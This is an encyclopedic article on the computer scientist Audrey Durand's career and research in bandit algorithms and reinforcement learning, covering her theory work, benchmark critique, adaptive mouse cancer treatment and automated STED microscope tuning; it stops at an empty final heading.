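# Audrey Durand: career and research in reinforcement learning for science and health

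## Education, appointments and main collaborators

Audrey Durand is a computer scientist at Université Laval in Quebec City who applies reinforcement learning mainly to health and laboratory science. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program acts, observes the result and adjusts its later actions to earn more reward. She is an associate professor with posts in two Laval departments, one for computer science and software engineering and the other for electrical and computer engineering, according to her newest official biography, *Audrey Durand*, from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR runs Canada's national AI strategy, and Durand has held one of its AI chairs since 2019. She is also an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montreal, and leads the research thrust on AI methods at Laval's Institute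 Intelligence and Data.

Most machine learning starts from an existing dataset, but Durand studies programs whose choices affect which data they get. Université Laval called this subject interactive learning in *La professeure Audrey Durand reçoit un prix AI In Research* (2025). A program that picks treatments, for instance, gets data only on how patients fare on the treatments it picked. If it drops a good treatment after a few unlucky results, it may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

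### Studies at Laval

Durand took all three of her degrees at Laval. The dates come from Institut intelligence et données' *Audrey Durand*: a bachelor's in computer engineering from 2004 to 2009, a master's in electrical engineering from 2009 to 2011, and a doctorate in electrical engineering from 2011 to 2018. (CIFAR has the first degree down as computer science, but Laval awarded it, and Laval's own pages agree on computer engineering.)

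During her master's, Durand worked with researchers in Laval's Department of Social and Preventive Medicine to evaluate and improve several prevention activities, according to *Audrey Durand*, a short biography that the Montreal AI consortium IVADO published while she was a postdoctoral researcher.

For her doctorate, she had scholarships from Quebec's research fund for nature and technology in 2011 and the federal science and engineering council in 2012. She worked in Laval's Computer Vision and Systems Laboratory under Christian Gagné, with Joelle Pineau of McGill University in Montreal as co-supervisor. Her 2018 thesis was titled *Déclinaisons de bandits et leurs applications* (roughly, "Variations on bandits and their applications"). Bandits are a family of mathematical problems that readers need to know about to understand much of her later research.

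### Bandit problems and regret

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines, each with a different average payout, and doesn't know which is best. She can explore by playing a machine she hardly knows, which teaches her something about it but may waste the coin, or exploit by playing the one that has paid best so far, which may not be the best available. A bandit problem is the task of balancing exploration and exploitation over many plays when the player sees only the result of the machine she chose.

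Durand traces the first use of the bandit idea to 1933, when the statistician William Thompson proposed a medical trial in which the results so far would change how treatments were assigned to later subjects. Such trials are now called adaptive trials. Herbert Robbins set out the bandit problem itself in 1952.

A bandit problem is a simplified reinforcement learning problem. In the full version, a program may make many moves before it receives any reward, which makes it hard to tell which move earned the reward. When a program learning chess loses a game, for example, the mistake could be anywhere in the previous forty moves. In the basic bandit problem, each choice brings its own result, and the options stay the same from one choice to the next. This leaves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, which is simple enough for mathematicians to prove results about.

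What they usually prove concerns regret, the expected reward lost by not having chosen the best option every time. Write μ* for the average payoff of the best option and μ(t) for the average payoff of whichever option the program picked at step t. The regret after T steps is then

R(T) = [μ* − μ(1)] + [μ* − μ(2)] + … + [μ* − μ(T)].

Suppose one treatment succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Each use of the worse treatment means 0.1 fewer successes on average, so ten uses give an expected regret of one success. Even if all ten patients recovered, the regret would still be one, because it is calculated from the true success rates rather than the actual outcomes. (Strictly, this is what Durand calls "pseudo-regret"; other versions count the rewards the program actually received.) Researchers can't calculate this regret from a real trial, because the true rates are unknown. They calculate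 it in simulations, where they set the rates, or prove that it cannot exceed some limit.

The growth of regret over time matters more than its size at any moment. If a doctor assigns the two treatments by coin toss, half the patients get the worse one for as long as the trial lasts. That comes to about 50 lost successes in 1,000 patients and 500 in 10,000. With a good bandit algorithm, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of patients, so treating ten times as many patients adds only a fixed amount to the loss.

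Upper confidence bound algorithms and Thompson sampling are two classic methods for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. Upper confidence bound algorithms compute the highest average payoff that the data so far make plausible for each option, then pick the option with the highest value. An option with only a few tries has a wide margin of uncertainty, so it gets another try. Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, chooses at random, picking each option with the probability that it is the best one, given a starting assumption and the results so far.

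Durand's thesis studies bandit problems that the casino picture is too simple to describe. In a contextual bandit, the best option depends on information the program sees before each choice, such as the size of a tumour, so the program has to learn a rule that matches options to situations. In a structured bandit, the options resemble one another to a known degree, like neighbouring settings on a dial. The program can use a result at one setting to estimate the results at nearby ones, which helps a great deal when there are too many settings to try separately.

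Durand's third variant has several conflicting goals. On a microscope, more laser light can give better contrast, but it also fades the fluorescent dye that makes the sample visible. A neuroscientist may be unable to write a formula for how much fading she would accept for a better picture, but she can choose the compromise she prefers from a few options. Durand therefore included the expert in the learning process and proved results about how far off the program's estimates can be before the expert's choice changes.

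### Supervisors and collaborators

Durand's thesis combines proofs, mouse experiments and microscopy, and she explains in the foreword and acknowledgements who helped with what.

Gagné is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Laval. In Université Laval's *Quatre chaires en intelligence artificielle* (2019), he described his research as the study of systems that must learn from little outside feedback, which matters when a person has to supply that feedback. Durand thanks him for the freedom and trust that let her define herself as an independent researcher.

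Pineau studies planning and learning in situations that a program can only partly observe, and applies the results to areas including robotics and health care, according to OpenUM's *Joelle Pineau*. She led Meta's Fundamental AI Research team until May 2025, as University Affairs reported in *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*. Durand calls her stay in Pineau's laboratory "a turning point" and says that Pineau was supervising her well before it was official. She credits Pineau's mentoring with giving her self-confidence and making her the researcher she became. Durand had already worked on prevention during her master's, so her interest in medicine predates her time in the laboratory.

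Odalric-Ambrym Maillard of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, in Lille, had the most influence on the mathematics in Durand's thesis. She writes that he would without doubt have been her third supervisor if she could have had one, and that the theoretical contributions of the thesis would never have taken the form they did without him. He helped her develop and follow her mathematical intuitions. In the process she found that she liked theoretical analysis, which she says changed how she thinks about research. They continued to collaborate after her degree, and CIFAR's selection of her publications includes a 2021 paper with Maillard on bandit problems that recur.

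Flavie Lavoie-Cardinal, now an associate professor in Laval's department of psychiatry and neuroscience, carried out all the experiments on the microscope. It uses stimulated emission depletion (STED), a laser technique that resolves finer detail than ordinary light microscopes can. Durand credits Lavoie-Cardinal's curiosity with starting some of the projects. Paul De Koninck, also at Laval, collaborated on the microscope experiments, and the three later published together in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

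For the mouse experiments, Durand worked with Georgios Mitsis of McGill and with Charis Achilleos, Demetris Iacovides and Katerina Strati of the University of Cyprus. Achilleos gave the mice their treatments. In both applications, specialists in other fields did the laboratory work, and Durand's main contribution was the method for deciding what to try next.

### From McGill back to Laval

According to Université Laval's *Audrey Durand*, she was a postdoctoral researcher at McGill and Mila from 2017 to 2019, so she started before completing her doctorate. She worked with Pineau again, on online decision-making and machine learning for health.

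Laval gives 2019 as the start of her professorship, without a month. A programme from June 2019 still lists her as a McGill postdoctoral researcher, and Laval counted her among its professors when it announced her CIFAR chair on 9 December. She most likely moved between those two dates, unless the programme was out of date.

The date of her promotion to associate professor is less certain. She held that rank by June 2025, when Women in AI, an international network for women in the field, named her one of three winners of its North American award for AI researcher of the year. Institut intelligence et données' *Rapport biennal 2023-2025* (2026) still lists her as *professeure adjointe*, or assistant professor, in an entry that mentions the same award. Mila's *Audrey Durand* gives the higher rank in its heading and the lower one in the text below. The assistant professor titles look outdated.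 CIFAR's biography also lists her as an associate professor but doesn't date the promotion.

### The CIFAR chair and Mila

In 2017 the Canadian government gave CIFAR, a private research organisation, $125 million to run a national AI strategy. The strategy includes a programme of research chairs, with $86.5 million over five years to recruit AI researchers and keep them in Canada. According to CIFAR's *Nomination de 29 chercheurs à la première cohorte de titulaires d'une chaire*, applications for the first group of chairs were reviewed by an international scientific committee with members from universities such as Stanford and Princeton and companies such as Google and Microsoft.

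Durand was among the 34 new chairs that CIFAR announced in December 2019, which brought the total to 80. Four of the 34 went to Laval. According to Université Laval, she and Pascal Germain received chairs for promising young researchers, worth $420,000 over five years. Gagné and François Laviolette, who had been one of her thesis examiners, received chairs for established researchers, worth $500,000 each. Durand said she would spend the money on funding students who joined her team. She planned to develop algorithms that learn to make better decisions by interacting with their surroundings, and to study practical uses in areas such as health. CIFAR renewed her chair in 2024.

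Durand's link with Mila also comes from the chair. The national strategy works through three institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Because none of them is in Quebec City, Laval's four chairs were attached to Mila. Durand is an associate member there in addition to being a professor at Laval, whereas Pineau is a core academic member. The affiliation gives Durand some presence in Montreal. Of the seven current students and postdoctoral researchers listed on her Mila page, five are at Laval and two are at Université de Montréal, and one of those two has a different principal supervisor.

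### The institute at Laval

At Laval, Durand helps run the Institute Intelligence and Data, which the university opened in January 2020. Its more than 100 researchers come from 11 Laval faculties and from other universities. They work in four areas: the physical environment; health and the life sciences; AI methods and data processing; and ethics, confidentiality and social acceptability.

Durand leads the thrust on AI methods and is a member of the one on health. Laval confirmed her leadership role in June 2025, and the profile on the institute's new website, Institut intelligence et données' *Audrey Durand*, still lists it. The role gives her some influence over the institute's direction because thrust leaders sit on its scientific committee with the heads of its four founding research centres. According to the institute's report, the committee helps management develop research and pass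 the results on to outside partners. It advises the institute's director, Gagné, who was Durand's doctoral supervisor.

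## Learning algorithms, their guarantees and benchmark tests

Much of Durand's research uses only mathematics or computer experiments. A proof about an algorithm applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but guarantees nothing when an assumption fails. Benchmark tests can show that an algorithm works where no proof exists, but only on the tasks tested.

### Kernel Thompson sampling

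In her thesis, Durand adapted Thompson sampling to structured bandits, where similar options have similar payoffs. Her version, Kernel Thompson sampling, estimates one payoff curve across all options instead of a separate average for each. At each step it draws a random curve that is plausible given the results so far, picks the option where that curve is highest, and updates the estimate with the new result.

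The estimate comes from kernel regression. It is closely related to the Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown curve from noisy points and measures how uncertain the estimate is at each place. A function called the kernel sets how much a result at one option counts at another. In *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization*, Durand, Maillard and Pineau (2017) ran simulations with options between 0 and 1. With their kernel, a result counts 61% as much at an option 0.3 away as it does at its own option, and about 1% as much at an option 0.9 away.

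Another number, the regularisation λ, controls how closely the estimate follows the data. After a single result y, the estimated payoff of that option is y/(1 + λ), which is close to y when λ is near zero and half of y when λ = 1. λ should be larger when the data are noisier. The target is λ = σ²/C², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and C is an upper limit on the complexity of the curve.

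Earlier guarantees required researchers to know σ in advance, because the proofs used it to calculate how far the estimated curve could be from the true one. The proofs also assumed that λ was fixed before the first observation. In practice σ is usually unknown, so people adjusted λ by rules of thumb as data came in. This made λ depend on the same random results as the estimate, so the proofs no longer applied.

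Durand and colleagues proved an error bound that remains valid as λ changes, as long as each value of λ depends only on past results and stays above a fixed positive minimum. They also derived upper and lower limits on σ that can be calculated from the data. Adaptive regularisation sets λ from the current upper limit, so regularisation is stronger at first, and the estimate follows the data more closely as the limit falls.

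With these tools they bounded the regret of Kernel Thompson sampling. With high probability, the regret after T choices among n options grows no faster than

C · γ(T) · √(T ln(nT)),

up to a constant factor. The term γ(T), called the information gain, measures how much the observations can reveal about the curve. It grows slowly for smooth curves, so the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

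The simulations had 100 options and noise of σ = 0.1. One version of the algorithm used the true σ, another used a fixed guess ten times too high, and a third started from the same guess and adapted. Over 100 runs, the adaptive version lost more at first, but its regret then grew at the same rate as that of the version using the true σ.

An upper confidence bound algorithm using the same estimates clearly beat kernel Thompson sampling. The proof required drawing curves from a wider range than the data suggested, and the authors concluded that this extra randomness may not be the best choice in practice. The guarantee still requires a value for C and the distance over which options resemble one another. If the payoff jumps sharply between neighbouring options, the program can misjudge one option from results at the next, and the bound may not hold.

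### The preference radius

In Durand's work on problems with several conflicting goals, an expert chooses among trade-offs based on estimates from the program, which contain errors. Durand introduced the preference radius to measure how large those errors can be before the expert's choice changes.

Suppose one microscope setting scores 8 for contrast and 4 for preserving the dye, and another scores 5 and 6. An expert who adds the scores prefers the first setting, 12 to 11. If each score can be off by up to 0.25, each total can be off by up to 0.5, so the two settings could tie at 11.5. Larger errors could reverse the choice.

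The radius depends on the expert as well as the options. Another expert might want the highest contrast among settings that score at least 3.9 for preserving the dye. She would also prefer the first setting, but an error of just over 0.1 could push it below her minimum. Durand worked through several such rules, including weighted sums and minimum requirements.

A large radius means that rough estimates are good enough, so the program can stop exploring sooner. Durand used the idea to analyse a version of Thompson sampling that draws plausible values for all of an option's scores together. Her simulations supported the analysis, though she described them as a preliminary investigation of learning with an expert involved. The analysis treats the expert's preferences as a fixed function, so it doesn't cover an expert who gets tired or changes their mind partway through.

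### Partial monitoring

Unlike a bandit player, who sees the payoff of the machine she chose, a program in partial monitoring may not see its reward or loss and has to learn from some other signal. Durand worked on this problem with Maxime Heuillet of Laval and Ola Ahmad of the technology company Thales.

Consider a program that sorts items into two classes and can pay an expert for the right answer:

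| Action | Loss if class 1 | Loss if class 2 | Signal received |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Predict class 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Predict class 2 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Ask the expert | 1 | 1 | True class |

Predicting the more likely class has an average loss of at most 0.5, so requesting the true class is never the best action, but the program learns nothing without it. Problems like this are called hard games because learning requires actions that are never best. In easy games, the program can learn enough from actions that might be best.

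The partial monitoring algorithm CBP has regret guarantees for both easy and hard games. Before 2024, algorithms that chose partly at random beat it in tests, but their guarantees covered only easy games. *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand, 2024) combined the two approaches in an algorithm called RandCBP.

CBP and RandCBP use the signals to estimate which of two actions has the lower expected loss. They treat the comparison as settled only if the estimated difference exceeds a margin of error. CBP calculates this margin from a formula, whereas RandCBP draws it at random from values up to CBP's. Smaller margins let the program settle comparisons sooner and explore less. The proof shows that the risk of settling a comparison wrongly because of a small margin becomes negligible over time.

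In easy games, RandCBP's expected regret grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In hard games, it grows roughly with the number of rounds to the power of two-thirds, so playing a thousand times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. CBP has the same growth rates, but RandCBP did better in simulations, with the lowest average regret in all four settings tested and a statistically clear lead over every rival in three. Another version, for cases where the best action depends on information seen beforehand, has guarantees for both kinds of game if that dependence is linear.

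The paper also presents a practical use, which is checking the error rate of a classifier after deployment. Each time the classifier predicts a class, the program must decide whether to check the prediction or let it pass. A check costs 1, and letting an error pass costs 1/τ, where τ is the highest acceptable error rate. If τ is 10%, a missed error costs 10. Letting a prediction pass then costs 0.5 on average at an error rate of 5%, but 2 at an error rate of 20%, so checking is worthwhile at the higher rate.

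Heuillet and colleagues tested this only on simulated classifiers with ten classes. RandCBP identified the classes with too many errors about as well as a method that used a full, preset number of checks. When errors and classes were evenly spread, it needed 15% fewer checks for a 2.5% threshold and 73% fewer for a 20% threshold. With uneven errors and classes, the reductions were 18% and 62%. The guarantee assumes that error rates stay fixed, but a real classifier's error rate may rise when its inputs change, which is one of the main reasons to monitor it.

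In a companion paper, *Neural Active Learning Meets the Partial Monitoring Framework*, Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand (2024) replaced the simple statistical models with neural networks. Their algorithm, NeuralCBP, decides when to ask an expert for a label. One network predicts the label and a second estimates the first one's error. On three of the multi-class datasets, NeuralCBP reduced regret by 15% to 40% compared with the next-best method.

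NeuralCBP can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others. In a test that separated odd from even handwritten digits, weighting false positives twice as heavily as false negatives reduced the average number of false positives from 336 to 136. The evidence for this is experimental, and the method doesn't scale well to large numbers of classes. Heuillet designed and ran the experiments. Durand helped develop the idea, supervised the work, edited the paper and helped obtain the funding.

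### Bounding the value of untested combinations

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build objects piece by piece and learn to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. This is useful for finding a varied set of good candidates, for example in drug discovery. A standard GFlowNet learns only from objects with measured rewards, which can be expensive to obtain.

In *Signal from Structure*, Larouche and Durand (2026) found a way to learn about untested objects when rewards have diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing the small one. For example, the more security cameras there are, the more likely a new one is to cover ground the others already cover.

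Let f be the reward of a combination, with f(a) = 3, f(a,b) = 5 and f(a,c) = 4. Adding c to a raises the reward by 4 − 3 = 1. Adding c to the larger set a,b can't raise it by more than that, so

f(a,b,c) ≤ 5 + 4 − 3 = 6.

Nobody has tested the combination a,b,c, but the network can learn from its limit of 6. The SUBo-GFN method calculates many such limits and trains on them alongside the measured rewards. If several limits apply to one combination, it keeps the lowest.

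One measurement can help with many combinations. Suppose the program must choose 15 items out of 1,000. Once it has measured a set of 14, any of the 986 remaining items could complete the set. The program can calculate a limit for each completed set if it has already measured how much the last item adds to a smaller set contained in the 14.

The tests used artificial networks of 1,000 points, where the goal was to choose up to 15 points with as many distinct neighbours as possible. With the same number of reward measurements, SUBo-GFN got training data for 30 to 171 times as many complete combinations as a standard GFlowNet. It also generally came close to the right probabilities much faster. On networks where almost every combination had the same reward, it performed about as well as the standard method.

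The limits have a cost, because they can be far above the true reward. Larouche and Durand proved that training on them makes the network produce tested combinations too rarely, and some untested ones too often. The bias disappears once the network has tested everything, though that is rarely practical in a large problem. And without diminishing returns the limits can simply be wrong. If b and c work much better together than apart, f(a,b,c) might be 9. All the tests used tasks where returns do diminish, so they don't show how the method copes when that assumption fails. (The authors used generative AI to help with the proofs, which they checked line by line.)

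### How benchmark choices change the ranking

Another of Durand's papers, *What are we measuring?* (listed by Mila), is about how far researchers can trust benchmark results. It examines MO-MuJoCo, a popular set of simulated robot tasks for testing reinforcement learning with several goals. In one task, a two-dimensional cheetah has to run forward while saving energy, according to *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

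Researchers often score algorithms on such tasks by hypervolume. With two goals, this is the area between the trade-offs an algorithm has found and a reference point that marks poor performance. The choice of reference point can change which algorithm ranks higher. Suppose one algorithm finds a policy that scores 10 for speed and 2 for saving energy, and another finds one that scores 6 and 4. The second algorithm ranks higher with a reference point of (0,0), where the areas are 20 and 24, but the first ranks higher with (5,0), where they are 10 and 4.

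Durand and her co-authors varied the reference point and four other evaluation settings, including normalisation, which rescales the goals to make them comparable. The ranking of two algorithms reversed in up to 47% of configurations. Normalisation alone accounted for nearly 69% of the variance in hypervolume, which left little for differences between the algorithms. Papers often don't report these settings, so readers can't tell whether a better score comes from a better algorithm.

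The critique also covers the benchmark's tasks. The designers made the goals by splitting an existing single reward, and the different robot bodies mostly pose the same trade-off. The best trade-offs seem to form a curve that bulges outwards, which suits algorithms that combine goals in a weighted sum. Such algorithms can miss a balanced compromise when the curve bends inwards. If the options score (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), no weighting ranks (4,4) first, even though some users would prefer it.

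### Epsilon-Scheduling

Durand has also worked on image classifiers that resist adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), Ngnawé, Heuillet and six colleagues, including Durand and Gagné, studied how to adapt an existing model to a new task while making it resistant to such inputs.

The usual method trains the model from the beginning on images altered at full strength. In experiments, this could stop the model from learning the task. With changes of up to 4 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness, one model took about 10 passes through the training data to start learning to recognise everyday objects, and more than 30 to start learning aircraft types. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

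Epsilon-Scheduling introduces the alterations gradually. For the first 12 of 50 passes, the model trains on ordinary images. The strength then rises steadily until pass 37, and stays at its maximum for the rest. The results for a model called Swin show both the benefit and the cost:

| Task and training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy at full-strength alteration | Average across strengths |
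|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft, fixed strength | 7.7% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Aircraft, scheduled | 73.8% | 32.0% | 53.8% |
| Dog breeds, fixed strength | 61.9% | 26.9% | 44.2% |
| Dog breeds, scheduled | 72.7% | 24.3% | 48.5% |

The last column shows expected robustness, a measure introduced in the same paper. It gives equal weight to every attack strength from zero to the maximum, so better accuracy on ordinary images can outweigh a loss under the strongest attack. The schedule improved this average in all 30 combinations of six models and five datasets, at both 4 and 8 steps of alteration. But under full-strength attacks of 4 steps, the fixed method was more accurate in 9 of the 30. Those 9 cases may matter more than the average for a system that faces a determined attacker.

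Ngnawé and colleagues chose the timing of the schedule using Swin on the aircraft task, one of the 30 combinations, so that result is not an independent test. The other 29 suggest that the timing works more widely. They tested only image classification and can't yet explain the delay mathematically. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a related study in Mila's list, compared 1,440 ways of training resistant image models. Convolutional networks, an older design than the now popular attention-based models, often did best if their original training had used large labelled datasets.

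## Laboratory experiments with mice and microscopes

Durand has also tested bandit algorithms on live mice and on neurons under a microscope. Each laboratory result uses up an animal's time or part of a sample, so the algorithms had to learn from tens or hundreds of results rather than the thousands a simulation can easily supply.

### The mouse study

To find out which drugs work best at each stage of a cancer, researchers need data on treatments given to large tumours as well as small ones. Randomised trials provide little data on the later stages because many animals get ineffective treatments, their tumours grow fast, and they die early. In *Contextual Bandits for Adapting Treatment in a Mouse Model*, Durand, Achilleos and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this by letting an algorithm choose better treatments as results came in, so that the mice would live longer and provide more data.

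The researchers used chemicals to induce skin tumours in mice. Twice a week they measured the tumours and chose one of four options: no treatment, the chemotherapy drug 5-FU, imiquimod (which modifies the immune response), or both drugs. The doses were fixed. They estimated a tumour's volume from its length l and width w as (π/6)(lw)^(3/2), which gives about 65 mm³ for a round tumour 5 mm across. A mouse entered the experiment when its largest tumour reached 3 mm. The researchers killed it when a tumour reached 10 mm or its health deteriorated badly.

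In the first phase, the researchers assigned treatments at random to six mice. They excluded one mouse whose tumours grew too slowly, two tumours that disappeared and one that merged with another. This left 163 records from 12 tumours on five mice, most of them taken when the tumours were small. Each record contains a tumour's volume, the treatment given and the volume at the next measurement.

### How GP BESA chooses

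Choosing a treatment for a tumour of known size is a contextual bandit problem, with the volume as the context. The first phase had produced 66 records for 5-FU but only 24 for imiquimod, and an estimate from 24 records is more likely to look good or bad by luck. Durand's algorithm, GP BESA, deals with this by comparing treatments on equal numbers of records. For a tumour of 100 mm³, it would compare the two drugs like this:

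1. Draw 24 of the 66 records for 5-FU at random, and use all 24 for imiquimod.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each set, giving two curves that predict the next volume from the current one.
3. Read both curves at 100 mm³ and pick the drug with the smaller predicted volume.

With four options, GP BESA runs a knockout tournament. If 5-FU beat imiquimod and was then compared with the combination, which had 31 records, it would draw 31 of 5-FU's 66 records.

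The random draws also make the algorithm explore. Where there are many records, different draws give similar curves, so the choice of treatment rarely changes. There are few records for large tumours, so the curve depends heavily on which ones the algorithm draws, and it tries different treatments. A Gaussian process also provides an uncertainty estimate, which GP BESA doesn't use.

This randomness was useful in practice because the mice lived in groups, and the algorithm received a group's results only after every mouse in it had died. Until then, an algorithm without randomness would have assigned the same treatment to every tumour of a given size.

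GP BESA chooses each treatment only for its expected effect at the next measurement, an approach Durand calls myopic in her thesis. It can't account for cases where a weaker treatment now would make a later one work better. Planning a whole course of treatment would have required good data across all tumour sizes, which the experiment was meant to collect.

In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation Using Sub-Sampled Gaussian Processes* (2015), Durand and Pineau tested an early version of the method in simulations built from the first-phase records. They reported less regret than with Thompson sampling or CGP-UCB, an upper confidence bound algorithm that uses Gaussian processes. These results led them to try the method in the laboratory. The 2018 paper compared GP BESA with CGP-UCB again, over 100 runs of 1,000 simulated treatments each. GP BESA had lower average regret under all three models of tumour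 response, and its results varied less.

The simulations were easier than the real experiment because each result reached the algorithm immediately. The simulated tumours and the settings of the two algorithms also came from the same 163 records. Durand and colleagues used the comparison to decide whether GP BESA was worth trying on animals and didn't claim that it was better in general.

### Results from ten mice

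The adaptive phase took two years and involved ten mice in four successive groups. The table shows how many times the mice received each treatment.

| Group | Mice | No treatment | 5-FU | Imiquimod | Both drugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First phase (random) | 5 | 42 | 66 | 24 | 31 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 50 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 5 | 39 | 40 |

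GP BESA favoured the combination from the start, and by group D it divided nearly all treatments between the combination and imiquimod alone. Durand and colleagues suggested that this alternation might be a way to avoid drug resistance. But the algorithm's only input was the tumour's current volume, so it had no record of which drugs a mouse had already received. Random draws between two treatments with similar predictions would produce the same pattern.

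The researchers compared the adaptive groups with three untreated mice, the five randomly treated mice from the first phase, and four mice that received only 5-FU. Lifetimes increased from each adaptive group to the next. Median lifetime in group D was more than 50% longer than with 5-FU alone, the best of the three comparison strategies. The last five mice provided 59 data points for tumours above 70 mm³, compared with 42 from the five first-phase mice.

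The paper's abstract attributes the 50% gain to an experiment on ten mice, but the gain comes from comparing the last three, Group D, with the four on 5-FU. Group D is a reasonable choice because the algorithm had the most data by then. But if the treatments made no difference, three mice would all outlive four others about once in 35 tries. The paper reports a significance test for the simulations but not for the mice's lifetimes, and it calls the animal results preliminary.

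The design also leaves other explanations open. Mice joined the groups in order of birth, not at random, so changes in the animals or their care over two years could have affected the trend. More seriously, no comparison group received imiquimod alone, or both drugs, at every treatment, although GP BESA chose one of those two options for 232 of its 261 treatments. Giving every mouse the combination throughout might have worked just as well, in which case the gain would come from the drugs and not from adapting the treatment to the tumour.

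The researchers killed a mouse once a tumour reached 10 mm, so "lifetime" partly measures how long the tumour took to reach that size. Slower growth is a benefit, but the experiment can't show how long the mice would have survived if they hadn't been killed.

The increase in data on large tumours is closer to the study's aim, although it too comes from five mice in each phase. The new records are also unevenly divided among treatments, with only 17 for 5-FU alone and 12 for no treatment across all ten mice. These are too few to show much about how either affects a large tumour.

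### Statistical problems of adaptive trials

Lopsided data can make standard statistical tests unreliable. Durand was one of seven authors who measured this problem under Joseph Jay Williams, a psychologist and computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

*Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) started from experiments in three university courses. Thompson sampling chose which help message each student saw after attempting a homework problem, and students rated the message. Instructors liked that the data could benefit current students. In one course, 60 of 68 students saw a worked solution, six saw a hint and two saw only the answer. The worked solution had the highest average rating, but with so few students in the other groups, the difference was not statistically significant.

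The team then simulated 5,000 experiments for each of several designs, with 785 participants per experiment and two options. When both options succeeded half the time, a standard test wrongly reported a difference in 13% of experiments that used Thompson sampling, rather than the expected 5%. When the success rates were 55% and 45%, the test detected the difference in 56% of experiments with Thompson sampling, compared with 81% with random assignment.

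The false positives arise when the algorithm largely stops assigning participants to an equally good treatment after early bad luck. That treatment's estimated success rate stays too low while the estimate for the other becomes more precise, so the test detects a difference that doesn't exist. Adding participants doesn't solve this, because the algorithm keeps assigning most of them to the other treatment. In a third of the simulations with equally good treatments, Thompson sampling ended with at least a 90% chance of assigning the next participant to one particular treatment.

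The test can miss a real difference between options because few participants receive the worse one, which leaves its estimated success rate too uncertain to rule out chance.

Williams and colleagues tried two corrections. One gives more weight to results from options that the algorithm was unlikely to choose at the time. The other simulates Thompson sampling many times with two equal options, records how large a gap it produces by chance, and raises the test's threshold to match.

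| Assignment and analysis | False positives | Real differences detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random, standard test | 5.0% | 81.2% |
| Thompson sampling, standard test | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| Thompson sampling, weighted results | 11.0% | 35.9% |
| Thompson sampling, raised threshold | 4.5% | 17.4% |

The raised threshold fixed the false positives, but the test then missed more than four in five real differences. Williams and colleagues concluded that better tests would not be enough and that the algorithms had to change, for example by assigning participants more evenly when the options seem close. Participants lose little from the extra exploration in such cases because the difference in reward is small.

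When the two options had success rates of 55% and 45%, Thompson sampling raised the simulated participants' average success rate from 50% to 53.6%, or about 28 more successes among 785 people. Whether this gain justifies a less reliable conclusion depends on how many people the conclusion will affect in the future.

These percentages don't apply directly to the mouse study, which used a different algorithm and compared lifetimes between separate groups of animals. The problem would arise if someone used the 261 adaptive records to compare the drugs.

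### Tuning a STED microscope

Durand's other laboratory application provides more data because a microscope can take 100 images in one session. A STED microscope scans a sample point by point. One laser makes the dye glow, and a second, ring-shaped beam suppresses the glow around the centre, which leaves a smaller glowing spot and produces a sharper image. In neurons, it can show a regular lattice of the protein actin, with rings about 180 nanometres apart. *Learning to Become an Expert* (Robitaille, 2018) showed that this lattice is invisible with a conventional confocal microscope.

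The user has to set the power of both lasers and the time the beam spends on each point. Stronger light fades the dye and can harm living cells. More time per point can strengthen the signal, but it slows the imaging and blurs proteins that move. Users usually test settings before the experiment begins. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the three settings, with five images per combination, would take 5,000 images, and the best combination might not suit the next sample.

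Durand, Wiesner and colleagues (2018), in *A machine learning approach for online automated optimization of super-resolution optical microscopy*, searched for good microscope settings while taking the images they needed. They used Kernel Thompson sampling, with a separate model for each goal. The program samples a plausible prediction of image quality and fading for every combination of settings and displays the predictions as a cloud of points. An expert picks the point with the best compromise, and the microscope takes an image with those settings. The expert rates the image, the program measures the fading, and both results update the models. The expert's preference radius determines how rough the predictions can be.

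To compare Kernel Thompson sampling with a grid search, the researchers replayed 468 existing images taken at 12 laser powers. Both methods drew on the same images, so neither could benefit from an easier sample. Over 100 trials of 60 images, failures accumulated at a steady rate with the grid search, but the rate slowed with Kernel Thompson sampling.

On preserved neurons, the program had 100 images to search 768 combinations of settings for each of three dyes. One dye, Alexa633, fades so easily that the researchers knew of no published STED work with it. The program found that Alexa633 could produce good images at an excitation power 15 times lower than one of the other dyes needed, though it did so less often than either of them. On living neurons, the program had 80 images to search 343 combinations. Image quality improved during the session, and fading stayed below 50% after two STED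 images.

The strongest argument for tuning during the experiment is that the best settings for living cells changed from day to day, and even between samples of the same protein. In one test, the researchers restricted the search to settings that had worked on a heavily dyed sample, then imaged a lightly dyed one. The actin rings were clearly visible in only 22 of 50 images. When they instead used settings that had worked on the lightly dyed sample, the rings were visible in 48 of 50. A biologist who reused the old settings could have concluded that the rings weren't there.

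A harder task combined imaging with stimulation. The researchers used a laser to release the signalling chemical glutamate beside a dendritic spine, a small protrusion where a neuron receives signals. They wanted both a good STED image and a response confined to that spine. The program achieved this in 10.7% of attempts at the beginning and 29.4% at the end.

### Replacing the expert

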